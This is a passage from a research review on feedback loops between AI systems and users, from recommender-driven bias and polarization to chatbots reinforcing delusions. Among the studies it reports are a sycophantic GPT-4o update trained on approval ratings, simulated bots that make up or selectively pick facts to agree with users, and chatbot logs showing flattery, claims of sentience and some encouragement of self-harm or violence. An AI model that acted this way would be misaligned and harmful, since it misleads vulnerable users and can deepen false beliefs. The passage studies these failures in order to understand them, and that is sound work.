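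Exceeding the limit removes the guarantee but does not always cause instability. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (July 2026), by the same pair, identified five ways such a design can fail. A best policy may exist but still let some opinions grow without bound. Policies may be able to approach the objective's optimal value but never reach it, so that no best policy exists. Even an objective that never rewards extreme opinions can fail if it does not penalize a growing one, since the best policy is then to leave that opinion alone. The other two failures involve the steady pull of people's own beliefs. A constant correction for that pull may leave an instability in place, or no such correction may exist.

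This assumes a platform that observes everyone's opinions exactly, knows who influences whom, and can recommend content without any limit on how extreme it is. No real platform can do that, so the condition is more useful as a warning about objectives than as a prediction about any particular platform.

### A bias passed to a machine and back

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured each half of such a loop directly in a series of experiments with 1,401 people in total. In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time, a small bias (d = 0.34, the effect size in standard deviations).

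The researchers then trained a neural network on those 5,000 judgements. It labelled 65.3% of new arrays "more sad", turning a bias of 3 percentage points into one of 15. The bias grew because the judgements were noisy. The network copied the 3-point bias without enlarging it when the labels were almost all correct and only slightly skewed towards "sad", but it answered "more sad" every time when the labels were random apart from the same skew. If 53% of the labels are "sad" and nothing in the pictures helps to predict which, always answering "sad" is the most accurate strategy.

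Another 50 people judged arrays first alone and then with the network as a partner. In each of 300 trials they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could change theirs. Glickman and Sharot counted only the answers people gave before seeing the network's. The share of "more sad" answers rose from 49.9% alone to an average of 56.3% with the network (d = 0.84), and reached 61.4% in the last block, as people learned the bias and applied it to new arrays.

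To test whether people pass on a bias in the same way, the researchers replaced the network with a group of people. After seeing the first group's answers, these people judged 54.8% of new arrays "more sad", not significantly different from the first group's percentage. Their answers had no significant effect on the people who saw them. In two further versions, the researchers lied about where the answers came from. Each row of the table covers a separate group of 50.

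| Who gave the answers | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Network | It was an AI | 6.4 |
| Network | It was a person | 3.9 |
| People | They came from an AI | 2.5 |
| People | They came from a person | 0.9 (not significant) |

The network's more biased answers and people's trust in AI both contributed to the effect. Participants who knew they were working with the network changed their answer in 33% of disagreements, compared with 11% for those who knew they were working with a person.

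The influence can also improve people's judgement. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, alone and with three algorithms. An accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points (d = 0.32). One that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points (d = 0.28). The two influences were about equally strong on a common scale, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had affected them more. This is a problem for Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's self-protecting users, who need to notice when their views have shifted.

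The face experiment allows a rough estimate of the loop gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a bias. A bias of 3 points in the first group grew to 15 in the network. The last group's bias then averaged 6 points and reached 11 by the end, which puts the gain between about two and four. If the gain stayed the same in every round, the bias would grow until it hit a ceiling.

The experiment covered only one pass through the loop, though. Glickman and Sharot never retrained the network on the people it had biased, who were not the people it had first learned from. The gain might well fall on later passes, since a network that already answers "more sad" nearly every time has little room to get worse. Participants working alone also tended to lose their initial bias with practice, and the researchers don't know how long the learned bias lasts. The experiments show that a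 machine can amplify a bias and pass it on to people, but not that repeated retraining would make the bias escalate.

### Experiments on feeds

People most often expect this kind of escalation in political feeds. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a copy of the YouTube interface. They altered the recommendations to create the one-sided conditions that critics of such systems describe. The changes affected what people watched, but Liu and colleagues detected no short-term polarizing effect on participants' attitudes.

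The result contradicts any model in which a few videos are enough to shift opinions. With the weights in the first table of this section, a reader's opinion would make 83% of its shift within five articles. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so a change that fast should have been visible.

Slow change is harder to rule out. In the model by Rossi and colleagues, a reader's final opinion depends on the ratio of the news weight to the prejudice weight, n/p, while the speed of change depends on their sum. Lowering both weights from 0.15 to 0.0015 doesn't change her final opinion, but after five articles she has moved only 1.5% of the way towards it, and she needs about 230 to get halfway. A short experiment therefore measures the speed of change but provides little information about her final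 opinion.

Piccardi and colleagues studied people for longer, and on their own feeds. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for a week. A language model picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up for some people and down for others without removing any. Northeastern Global News reports that feelings towards the opposing party cooled by about 2 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw more of these posts, and warmed by about 2 points among those who saw fewer.

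The two studies are compatible. Liu and colleagues varied the political slant of videos and measured attitudes, whereas Piccardi and colleagues varied hostility and measured feelings about opponents, which may change more easily than attitudes. An effect of 2 points in a week could be the full effect or the start of a larger change, and one week of data isn't enough to tell which.

In both experiments, the researchers decided how to skew the recommendations, so they measured how a feed affects people but not how people's reactions then change the feed. Estimating the loop gain would require measuring both effects for the same people over several rounds of retraining.

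### Training a chatbot on approval

Chatbot companies also train on their users' reactions. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI later explained that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had already had five major updates by then. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

The loop reinforces itself only if flattery also makes people respond better to flattery. Some evidence suggests it does. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies increase users' trust in a chatbot and their preference for it.

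A simple calculation shows why the weight on approval matters so much. Let f be the amount of flattery in a model's replies. Suppose training gives weight w to approval, which rises by c for each unit of flattery, and weight 1 − w to accuracy, which falls by f²/2. The reward is then highest at f = r·c, where r = w/(1 − w). If users who are used to flattery reward it more, so that c = c₀ + κf, each retraining gives

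f(t+1) = r·c₀ + r·κ·f(t)

This is the football equation again, with r·κ as the loop gain. Raising w from 0.2 to 0.5 makes r four times as large. With κ at 0.8, the gain rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and flattery settles at a level 16 times as high. Increasing the weight on approval therefore strengthens both the initial push and the feedback.

If flattery had settled under the old weight, the first update would make it four times as high. The rest of the increase would follow over later rounds as users' ratings changed, so a test of a single update would miss it. In April 2025 OpenAI's tests missed even the immediate change. None of them checked for excessive friendliness, and the company released the update although some expert testers had raised concerns, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*.

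OpenAI withdrew the update within days, before it could train another version on the ratings of users who had grown used to the flattering one. The episode is evidence that giving weight to users' approval in training can produce sycophancy, but it can't be used to estimate κ. To measure κ, a company would have to compare how people rate the same flattering reply before and after they spend weeks using a more sycophantic model.

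## Models of how a chatbot and a user strengthen a false belief (2025 to 2026)

A chatbot can reinforce a belief within a single conversation, without retraining, because each reply depends on what the user has already written. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that this loop can draw vulnerable people into delusions. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. In the chatbot version, the user's conviction and the chatbot's agreement strengthen each other.

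Dohnány and colleagues trace the loop's gain to features of both sides:

| Side | Feature | How it can strengthen the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Sycophancy | It endorses the belief that the user has voiced |
| Chatbot | Role-play | It takes on a character and tone that fit the conversation so far |
| Chatbot | Overcorrection | It gives up a sound objection when the user pushes back |
| Chatbot | Human-like, companionable manner | The user comes to treat it as a friend |
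| User | Confirmation bias | Agreement counts for more than disagreement |
| User | Motivated reasoning | Comforting conclusions win |
| User | Anthropomorphism | The user credits the chatbot with understanding and intentions |

This feedback may be stronger in some people than in others. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, so each reply may shift their beliefs more. Isolated people talk to chatbots more and have fewer friends to contradict them. Two of the researchers work in UK mental health clinics and have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania, although such cases can't establish causation.

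Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea by running 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One copy played a chatbot and the other played a user whose colleagues had not invited him to lunch. The chatbot's paranoia in one message predicted the user's in the next, with a coefficient of 0.374, and the user's predicted the chatbot's with a coefficient of 0.450. In the toy model of a user and a chatbot, influence of these strengths would make paranoia escalate only if each side also kept more than 59% of its own previous level from one turn to the next. The researchers had also told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so part of the measured influence came from those instructions.

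*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the name "folie à deux". In the classic condition, a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone close who doesn't have psychosis, and a chatbot doesn't have psychosis. Dohnány and colleagues don't claim that it does. The loop they describe requires only that the chatbot's replies vary with what the user writes, so the objection doesn't affect their proposed mechanism.

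### A rational user and an agreeable bot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether a spiral requires any human bias at all. Their simulated user reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. She wants to know whether vaccines are dangerous. In the model they are safe, and she starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

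1. She voices an opinion at random, in proportion to her belief. If she thinks danger is 60% likely, she says "dangerous" 60% of the time.
2. The bot looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
3. With probability π, the bot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
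4. She updates her belief. Because she takes the bot to be impartial, a reply that points to danger multiplies her odds on danger by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A reply that points to safety divides them by 1.5.

Suppose she mentions doubts about the flu shot. The bot invents a study linking vaccines to autism, and her belief that the shot is dangerous rises to 60%. She repeats her doubts, the bot tells her about a child's severe allergic reaction, and her belief rises to 69%. Then she mentions that her doctor recommends the shot. The bot responds with a reassuring headline, and her belief falls back to 60%. The bot supports whatever she said last, without aiming to convince her of anything.

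Chandra and colleagues call it a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false belief within 100 rounds. If she starts at 50%, this takes 12 more replies pointing to danger than to safety, since 99% certainty means odds of 99 to 1 and 1.5¹² is about 130. The table shows how early the outcome is settled when the bot always flatters (π = 1). Its last column follows from the four rules.

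| Lead of replies pointing to danger | Her belief in danger | Chance that she ends up sure of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 74% |
| 2 | 69% | 90% |
| 3 | 77% | 97% |

With smaller values of π, the honest replies pull her back towards the truth. If her belief in danger is p, the next reply points to danger with probability

π·p + 0.4·(1 − π)

Her belief tends to grow when this exceeds one half, that is, when p is above 0.4 + 0.1/π. This tipping point is 50% for a bot that always flatters and 60% for one that flatters half the time. If π is below one sixth, there is no tipping point, and the honest replies outweigh the flattering ones on average, however convinced she is.

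Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 values of π. With an impartial bot, bad luck alone produced a spiral in fewer than 1% of conversations. The rate rose with π, up to 50%, and was already significantly higher than the impartial bot's at π = 0.1. That value is below the one-sixth limit, but flattery still weakens the pull of the truth, so a run of misleading facts can move the user further toward the false belief before it ends. As a rough guide to π in real chatbots, the paper cites 2025 measurements of 50% to 70%.

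A second set of simulations tested the effect of falsehood without flattery. A bot that made up replies at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused spirals, but significantly fewer than the flattering bot at every value of π above zero. Its errors don't depend on the user's earlier ones, so no feedback loop amplifies them.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied a milder bot, which draws examples as if the user's opinion were true. If the user puts the chance of danger at 60%, the bot's reply points to danger 52% of the time, which raises her estimate to 69%, and to safety 48% of the time, which lowers it to 50%. Her average estimate is still exactly 60%, so a population of such users learns nothing on average, even though each user becomes more certain of one answer or the other.

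Batista and Griffiths also tested this on people. They showed 557 participants the numbers 2-4-6 and asked for the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. Over three rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 supplied further examples. Among participants who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. Only 5.9% found it with the chatbot's default behaviour, and this group's confidence rose about as much as that of participants whose chatbot was set up to confirm their guesses. When the examples were chosen to contradict people's guesses, 14.1% found the rule. The experiment supports the claim that agreeable evidence can raise confidence without improving accuracy, but it took most people about five minutes, and participants had no stake in the answer.

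### A truthful bot and a warned user

In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a bot that could report only true facts caused fewer spirals than one that could make things up, but the rate of spirals still rose with π.

The bot's choice between two facts explains why. Only 40% of all facts point to danger, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of any two does. A user who keeps saying "dangerous" to a bot that always flatters therefore gets a supporting fact 64% of the time. If vaccines really were dangerous, an impartial bot would give her one only 60% of the time. The flattering bot's statements are all true, but together they look slightly more alarming than that. The ban on invention does raise the tipping point from 50% to about 71%, but it would hardly constrain a bot with ten facts to choose from, which would find a supporting one more than 99% of the time.

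Another remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who knows how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies, but not how often it is sycophantic (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and estimates both π and the facts about vaccines during the conversation. The warning greatly lowered the rate of spiralling. When the bot could invent facts, the rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial bot for π between 0.1 and 0.5. It fell from 0.6 upwards because heavy flattery is easy to spot.

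Some risk remains because a bot that flatters only occasionally is still informative, so a rational user shouldn't ignore it. Sometimes its flattery happens to form a pattern that looks like information. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics that a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate can raise the conviction rate even if the judge knows the strategy.

The remaining risk is small, however. Someone who is right about how the evidence is produced can reach odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a falsehood in at most one case in 99. The warned user meets that condition on average across all values of π, so her average rate of spiralling can't exceed about 1%, whether the bot invents evidence or selects it. Chandra and colleagues argue that small rates still matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's Sam Altman, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

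Real users may also do worse than the ideal user. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both kept spiralling even after they began to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy.

For a warned user, a sycophantic bot that selected which truths to tell was more dangerous than one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the selector's flattery is harder to detect. If the user voices each opinion equally often, an impartial bot agrees half the time, a fully sycophantic selector 74% of the time, and a fully sycophantic inventor always. An impartial bot would agree ten times in a row in only about one in a thousand conversations, so the user can soon detect the inventor. But an impartial bot would agree at least seven times out of ten 17% of the time, so the selector's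 rate of agreement is weaker evidence of sycophancy.

She also has a reason to keep listening to the selector after she realizes that it selects its facts. She can learn nothing from a bot that she knows invents whatever suits her, but she can still learn from a true fact that was selected. After hearing one, she should multiply her odds by 1.31, rather than by the 1.5 she would have used before she knew.

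*The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) examines what happens when this user talks to a friend. In Konigsberg's version of the simulations, about 45% of unwarned users became deluded at a high sycophancy rate and almost no warned users did, yet warned users still affected their friends' beliefs 85% to 95% as much as unwarned users did. He concludes that vigilance protects the user and hardly anyone else. However, his measure compares the friend with someone whose acquaintance had learned the truth from an impartial bot. It therefore counts as harm when a warned user sensibly stays undecided and has no truth to pass on. Much of the effect may come from friends not learning the truth, rather than from false beliefs spreading.

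### A landscape with two valleys

The pitchfork model by Ghosh and colleagues does without individual messages and lets conviction change continuously. Its variable H, the logarithm of the odds on the delusion, is zero at 50% and 2.2 at 90%. It obeys

dH/dt = a·H + r₁·(1 + e^(−H)) − r₂·(1 + e^H)

Here *a* is the loop strength, the echo gain times the flattery gain. Without the assistant, the user drifts into the delusion at rate r₁ and out of it at rate r₂, so his belief settles at r₁/(r₁ + r₂).

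If both rates are 0.5, the threshold is a = 1. Above it, the model follows the same equations as a ball rolling through thick syrup over two valleys separated by a ridge, where each valley is a resting state. The table gives the height of the ridge above the valley floors and the amount of steady outside evidence needed to remove the delusional valley.

| Loop strength a | Belief in the delusional valley | Height of the ridge | Evidence needed |
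|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | No such valley | – | – |
| 1.5 | 84% | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 2.0 | 90% | 1.27 | 0.90 |

Unequal rates favor one belief over the other. A user with r₁ = 0.6 and r₂ = 0.4 would give the delusion 60% on his own. At a = 2, his belief in the delusion settles at 93% if it starts above 39%, and at 16% if it starts below. If he starts out undecided, at 50%, it therefore rises to 93%.

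The quality of the assistant's sources varies at random from reply to reply. This noise can push a user over the ridge in either direction when several good or bad sources come in a row. Crossings become much rarer as the ridge rises. At a noise level that Ghosh and colleagues use in several illustrations, raising a from 1.5 to 2 makes crossings several hundred times rarer.

Noise matters most near the top of the ridge, where it can send users with the same starting point into different valleys. Ghosh and colleagues use this idea in a test that anyone can run. The user starts several separate conversations from an undecided position, leans slightly one way or the other in each, and checks whether the assistant gives conflicting evidence to match each lean.

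Outside evidence adds a steady push of −k·μ to the equation, where μ measures how strongly the sources point to reality and k how much weight the user gives them. Once the push exceeds the value in the table's last column, the delusional valley disappears in a saddle-node bifurcation and the user slides into the realistic one. He stays there even if the evidence stops, provided it lasted long enough to carry him past the ridge. This is the most hopeful result in the paper, but it assumes that k stays the same however convinced he is. Someone deep in a delusion may dismiss whatever contradicts it.

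The assistant can also choose which evidence the user sees. Ghosh and colleagues represent a truthful but selective bot by setting μ = −b·H, so the more the user believes, the more the bot's sources agree with him. The push −k·μ then becomes +k·b·H, which adds k·b to the loop strength. A loop with a = 0.8 would be stable without this selection, but with k = 0.5 and b = 1 its strength rises to 1.3 and two valleys form. Chandra and colleagues reached the same conclusion about selective truth by a very different method.

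*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) adds a social network in which each user also conforms to their neighbours, and a few well-connected "teachers" move steadily away from the delusion. The teachers have a fixed budget, defined as their share of connections times their speed. If they begin by firmly sharing the delusion, a few fast teachers work better in the model than many slow ones. Both arrangements produce the same growing pull towards reality, but a larger group also spreads more of its own initial error. If the teachers are well informed from the start, many slow ones work better. The teachers' success is partly built into the model, because their conviction grows without limit and must eventually overcome any valley.

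### What counts as escalation

The two models differ in what limits the user's confidence in a belief. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, nothing pulls the user's belief back toward 50%, so the effects of the bot's replies add up and her certainty can approach 100%. Her only mistake is to treat the bot's biased replies as independent evidence. Given that mistake, she updates her belief correctly at each step.

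In the model by Ghosh and colleagues, the user's scepticism pulls him back towards a balanced state. Escalation begins when the feedback loop overpowers this pull and the balanced state becomes unstable. The pull grows exponentially as he becomes more certain, which limits how far he goes. For him to settle at 99% confidence in the false belief, the strength of the loop, a, would have to be almost 11 times the threshold at which escalation begins.

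A break from the chatbot would distinguish them. The rational user would come back as sure as when she left, because nothing would have happened to change her estimate. The other user would have drifted towards his natural level, and might have crossed the ridge if that level is on the far side.

### Conversations that level off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, challenged the assumption that language models stray further and further as a conversation gets longer. In one task, models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the requests grew steadily more at odds with that format, asking for a chattier tone or a personal anecdote. At each of eight turns, the researchers measured how far a model's word probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, their reference. They fitted the line

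change in divergence = c + b·(current divergence)

If b is negative, large divergences tend to shrink, and the resting level is −c/b. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, c was 15.5 and b was −1.05, so the resting level was 14.8. Dongre and colleagues found that b was negative for every model they fitted, and they conclude that drift settles at a level that reminders can lower.

The fitted slopes support a weaker conclusion. Each turn multiplies the distance from the resting level by 1 + b, which is −0.05 for this model, so almost nothing carries over from one turn to the next. Random variation around a fixed average would give the same slope of about −1 without any restoring force. Stability also requires b to stay above −2. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, b was −2.44. Taken literally, this means swings grow by 44% a turn, but it more likely reflects too few turns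 than real instability.

Reminders cut average divergence by 6% to 12% in a separate set of customer-service conversations. In the rewriting task, they lowered the estimated resting level for GPT-4.1 and the smaller Llama, but the larger Llama's rose slightly.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations ended in a style and content typical of that model, largely regardless of the topic. When two different models debated, each shifted the other towards its own typical style and content, but to unequal degrees. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners and changed little itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

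A conversation that levels off can still be harmful. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's 2025 report that more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. Those conversations also settled, but at an extreme. Runaway escalation eventually reaches a limit too, so levelling off is evidence against it only if the limit is close to where the conversation began.

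Neither experiment reproduces the feedback loop that worries Dohnány and colleagues, because no human took part. In the rewriting task, the requests also followed a fixed script, so giving in to one request did not make the next one stronger, as a spiral would require.

A spiral also needs beliefs that last from one turn to the next. The rational user forgets nothing, and this retention rate matters more than any other number in her model. Suppose her log-odds faded by 10% each turn and the bot always agreed with her. Starting from 50%, her belief in danger would level off at 98.3%, below the 99% that defines a spiral. If she kept only 60% of her log-odds each turn, as in the toy model, her belief would level off at 73%.

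## What chat records and tests show about delusional conversations

Real chat records give some idea of how long the effect of a delusional message lasts. For *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta and colleagues collected 390,447 messages from 19 people who had shown delusional thinking while using chatbots. The participants came from a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them, or through media contacts. Many believed the chatbot was sentient, or that they had found a scientific theory with a mystical side.

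A language model labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, using the three messages before it as context. Jokes, fiction and figures of speech did not count. It flagged 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'. These labels are rough, because when three people judged a sample, they rejected the label by majority vote for about a third of the flagged user messages and a quarter of the flagged chatbot messages. The three also agreed with one another only moderately.

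### Four paths of influence

The statistical model treats every delusional message as a push that makes later delusional messages more likely and then fades. The pushes travel along four paths: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each of them to their own later messages. For the user, the equations are

log-odds = α + β₁·z₁ + β₂·z₂

z(t) = e^(−λ)·[z(t−1) + u(t)]

The first line gives the log-odds that his next message is delusional. α is his baseline, z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's delusional messages, z₂ is the accumulated influence of his own, and β₁ and β₂ are their weights. The second line gives how each influence changes over time, where u(t) is the number of new delusional messages from that source and λ is the rate at which their influence decays. The chatbot has a matching set of equations, and all the influences start at zero in a new conversation.

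The table gives the average estimates. Half-lives count the turns taken by whoever receives the push, and the last three columns are in log-odds. The fourth and fifth columns follow from the equations, and the last is the average Mehta and colleagues found across the records.

| Path | Strength β | Half-life | Push on the next message | Total push on all later messages | Average push in the records |
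|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 4.0 | 1.09 |
| User to himself | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.0 | 0.39 |

Decay applies to a new message immediately, so β overstates the message's effect. For a user with average values, the baseline of −2.98 means a 4.8% chance of a delusional message. A delusional reply from the chatbot adds 1.25 × e^(−0.86), or 0.53, which raises the chance to 7.9%. Adding the full 1.25 would raise it to 15.1%. A delusional message from the user raises the chance of a delusional reply from 7.1% to 21.2%.

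The user's influence on the chatbot is stronger at first, but the chatbot's influence on the user fades more slowly and is larger by the third turn. A single delusional message from the user has a greater total effect over all later turns than one from the chatbot. The chatbots' average influence in the records was still higher, partly because they sent more than twice as many delusional messages as the users did.

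Both effects are small compared with the chatbot's influence on itself. If all the chatbot's recent replies had been delusional, its next one would be delusional about 80% of the time, even if the user had written nothing delusional. If all the user's recent messages had been delusional and none of the chatbot's had, the user's next message would be delusional about half the time. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel because the user can start the delusion and the chatbot then keeps it going.

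### What a better fit can establish

Mehta and colleagues tested whether chatbots influence users at all by refitting the model without the path from chatbot to user. The full model fitted significantly better, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 for three extra parameters (the path's average strength, its variation between people and its rate of decay). The statistic is large partly because there are many messages. On average, the full model assigned a probability only about 0.8% higher, in relative terms, to what a user actually did than the reduced model did.

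This is evidence that users and chatbots are coupled, at least among 19 people selected because they had delusions. It does not show that the loop gain exceeds 1, and Mehta and colleagues do not compute a stability threshold.

A rough calculation from the average estimates suggests that, at the recorded rates, raising the chatbot's share of delusional messages by one percentage point would eventually raise the user's share by about 0.19 points. Raising the user's share by one point would raise the chatbot's by about 1.8 points. Multiplying the two effects gives a gain of about 0.35, which is below 1, so a disturbance would die out. But if 25% of the user's messages and 40% of the chatbot's were delusional, the gain would be well above 1 and a disturbance would grow, because the chatbot's own earlier messages would be almost enough to sustain its delusional replies. Averages over 19 very different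 people can't show which case applies to any of them.

A chatbot's reply can also predict the user's next message without causing it. Suppose a man who privately believes that he is being followed mentions a grey car outside his house. The chatbot spells out the suspicion, and he agrees in his next message. The reply predicts his message, but he might have written much the same thing without it. The language model that labelled the messages also saw the preceding ones, so it may have been more likely to flag an ambiguous message from the user when it followed a delusional reply. Studies of neural interfaces face a similar difficulty, because a change in conditions can look like a change in the user.

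The half-lives also don't measure how long a belief lasts. About 75% of a user's influence on himself survives from one of his turns to the next, more than the 60% in the toy model of a user and a chatbot, but this figure describes only what he writes. If he breaks off to ask for a recipe, his next few messages will be ordinary while he believes as firmly as before.

### What the chatbots wrote

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) looked for 28 kinds of statement in a collection of almost the same size, also from 19 people and partly from a support group. Chatbots showed some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages, but that figure includes replies that only summarize what the user said, as a good listener might. The 37.5% of messages that attributed grand significance to users or their ideas are harder to defend.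 One chatbot told a user that his idea was the kind that turns into intellectual property worth billions.

Users and chatbots also echoed each other's affection. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to write them and also stay longer.

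The researchers checked by hand every message that the labelling program had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 that expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it: a third in the summary and 17% in the main text.

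All these rates come from people who reported harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether chatbots flatter these people more than they flatter everyone else.

### Whether chatbots cause delusions or colour them

People had delusions about new technology long before chatbots existed. Moore and colleagues mention a classic 1919 account of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, in one version through invisible wires attached to the bed. Later patients thought that radios were listening to them or that satellites were spying on them. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), cited by Mehta and colleagues, are among those who conclude from this history that a technology can shape the content of a delusion without causing it. Mehta and colleagues also cite Pierre and colleagues (2025), who described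 a single patient's chatbot-related psychosis, for the possibility that the delusions would have followed much the same course whatever the chatbot had replied.

The usual argument that chatbots affect delusions differently from older technology is that a radio doesn't reply. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the psychosis researcher Hamilton Morrin accepts that the themes of these delusions are old, but argues that a system that converses, shows signs of empathy and reinforces a person's beliefs is different from anything earlier patients had. This is a reason to expect an effect, but it isn't a measurement of one.

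Mehta and colleagues' comparison of the two models is evidence against the strongest version of the sceptical view, that chatbots merely echo their users, because the chatbot's messages helped to predict the user's. The comparison doesn't rule out a milder version, that a chatbot could make an ill person talk about his delusion more often without making the illness worse or longer.

The distinction between introducing a delusional idea and reinforcing one may matter less than it seems, because whether a delusion is a clinical problem often depends on how firmly the person holds it and how much of their attention it takes up. Many people live comfortably with odd beliefs. Mehta and colleagues suggest that a chatbot might turn such a belief into an illness by returning to it again and again, in which case it would have caused the illness without supplying the idea.

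Psychosis linked to AI was rare in the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, according to a *JAMA Psychiatry* study described in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of the cases were in people having their first episode of psychosis.

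That figure has two possible explanations. Chatbots may have triggered a first episode in people who would otherwise have avoided one. But people in a first episode often don't yet know they are ill, so they may be more likely to take their ideas to a chatbot than patients who have learned to recognize the signs. Records would also miss anyone who never mentioned a chatbot to a clinician. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" rather than "AI psychosis" because nobody has yet established that the relationship is causal.

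It would be unethical to give some vulnerable people a more agreeable chatbot to test whether it worsens delusions, but sudden changes to a model might provide similar evidence. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, the timing did not depend on how any user was feeling. Comparing the same people's messages shortly before and after such a change would therefore give better evidence of cause than the donated logs can.

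### Tests with simulated users

Researchers can have a language model play the user, which lets them test the chatbot's side of the loop without putting anyone at risk. In Spiral-Bench, a test by the independent researcher Sam Paech, the model Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each, on themes such as conspiracies, mania and new theories of physics. A third model grades every reply for behaviours such as pushback, flattery and reinforcing delusions. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reported the first scores in 2025, on a scale where higher is safer. GPT-5 scored 87 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4.

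Such tests usually reach the chatbot through an API, the connection that software developers use, whereas most people use an app or a website. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) checked whether this matters by running 14 of the Spiral-Bench openings with GPT-4o and GPT-5, each through both the API and the ChatGPT website, for a total of 56 conversations. Research assistants copied every message across by hand for the website conversations. Two research assistants graded each reply.

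GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website. It also referred the user to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. GPT-5, by contrast, behaved slightly worse on the website, but GPT-4o still showed three times as much bad behaviour there as GPT-5. However, GPT-5 averaged nearly one sycophantic remark per reply.

Results also went out of date quickly. In API tests in August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October the ratio was roughly reversed, although OpenAI still offered the model under the same name. A test of a named model may therefore be a poor guide to the model people are using two months later.

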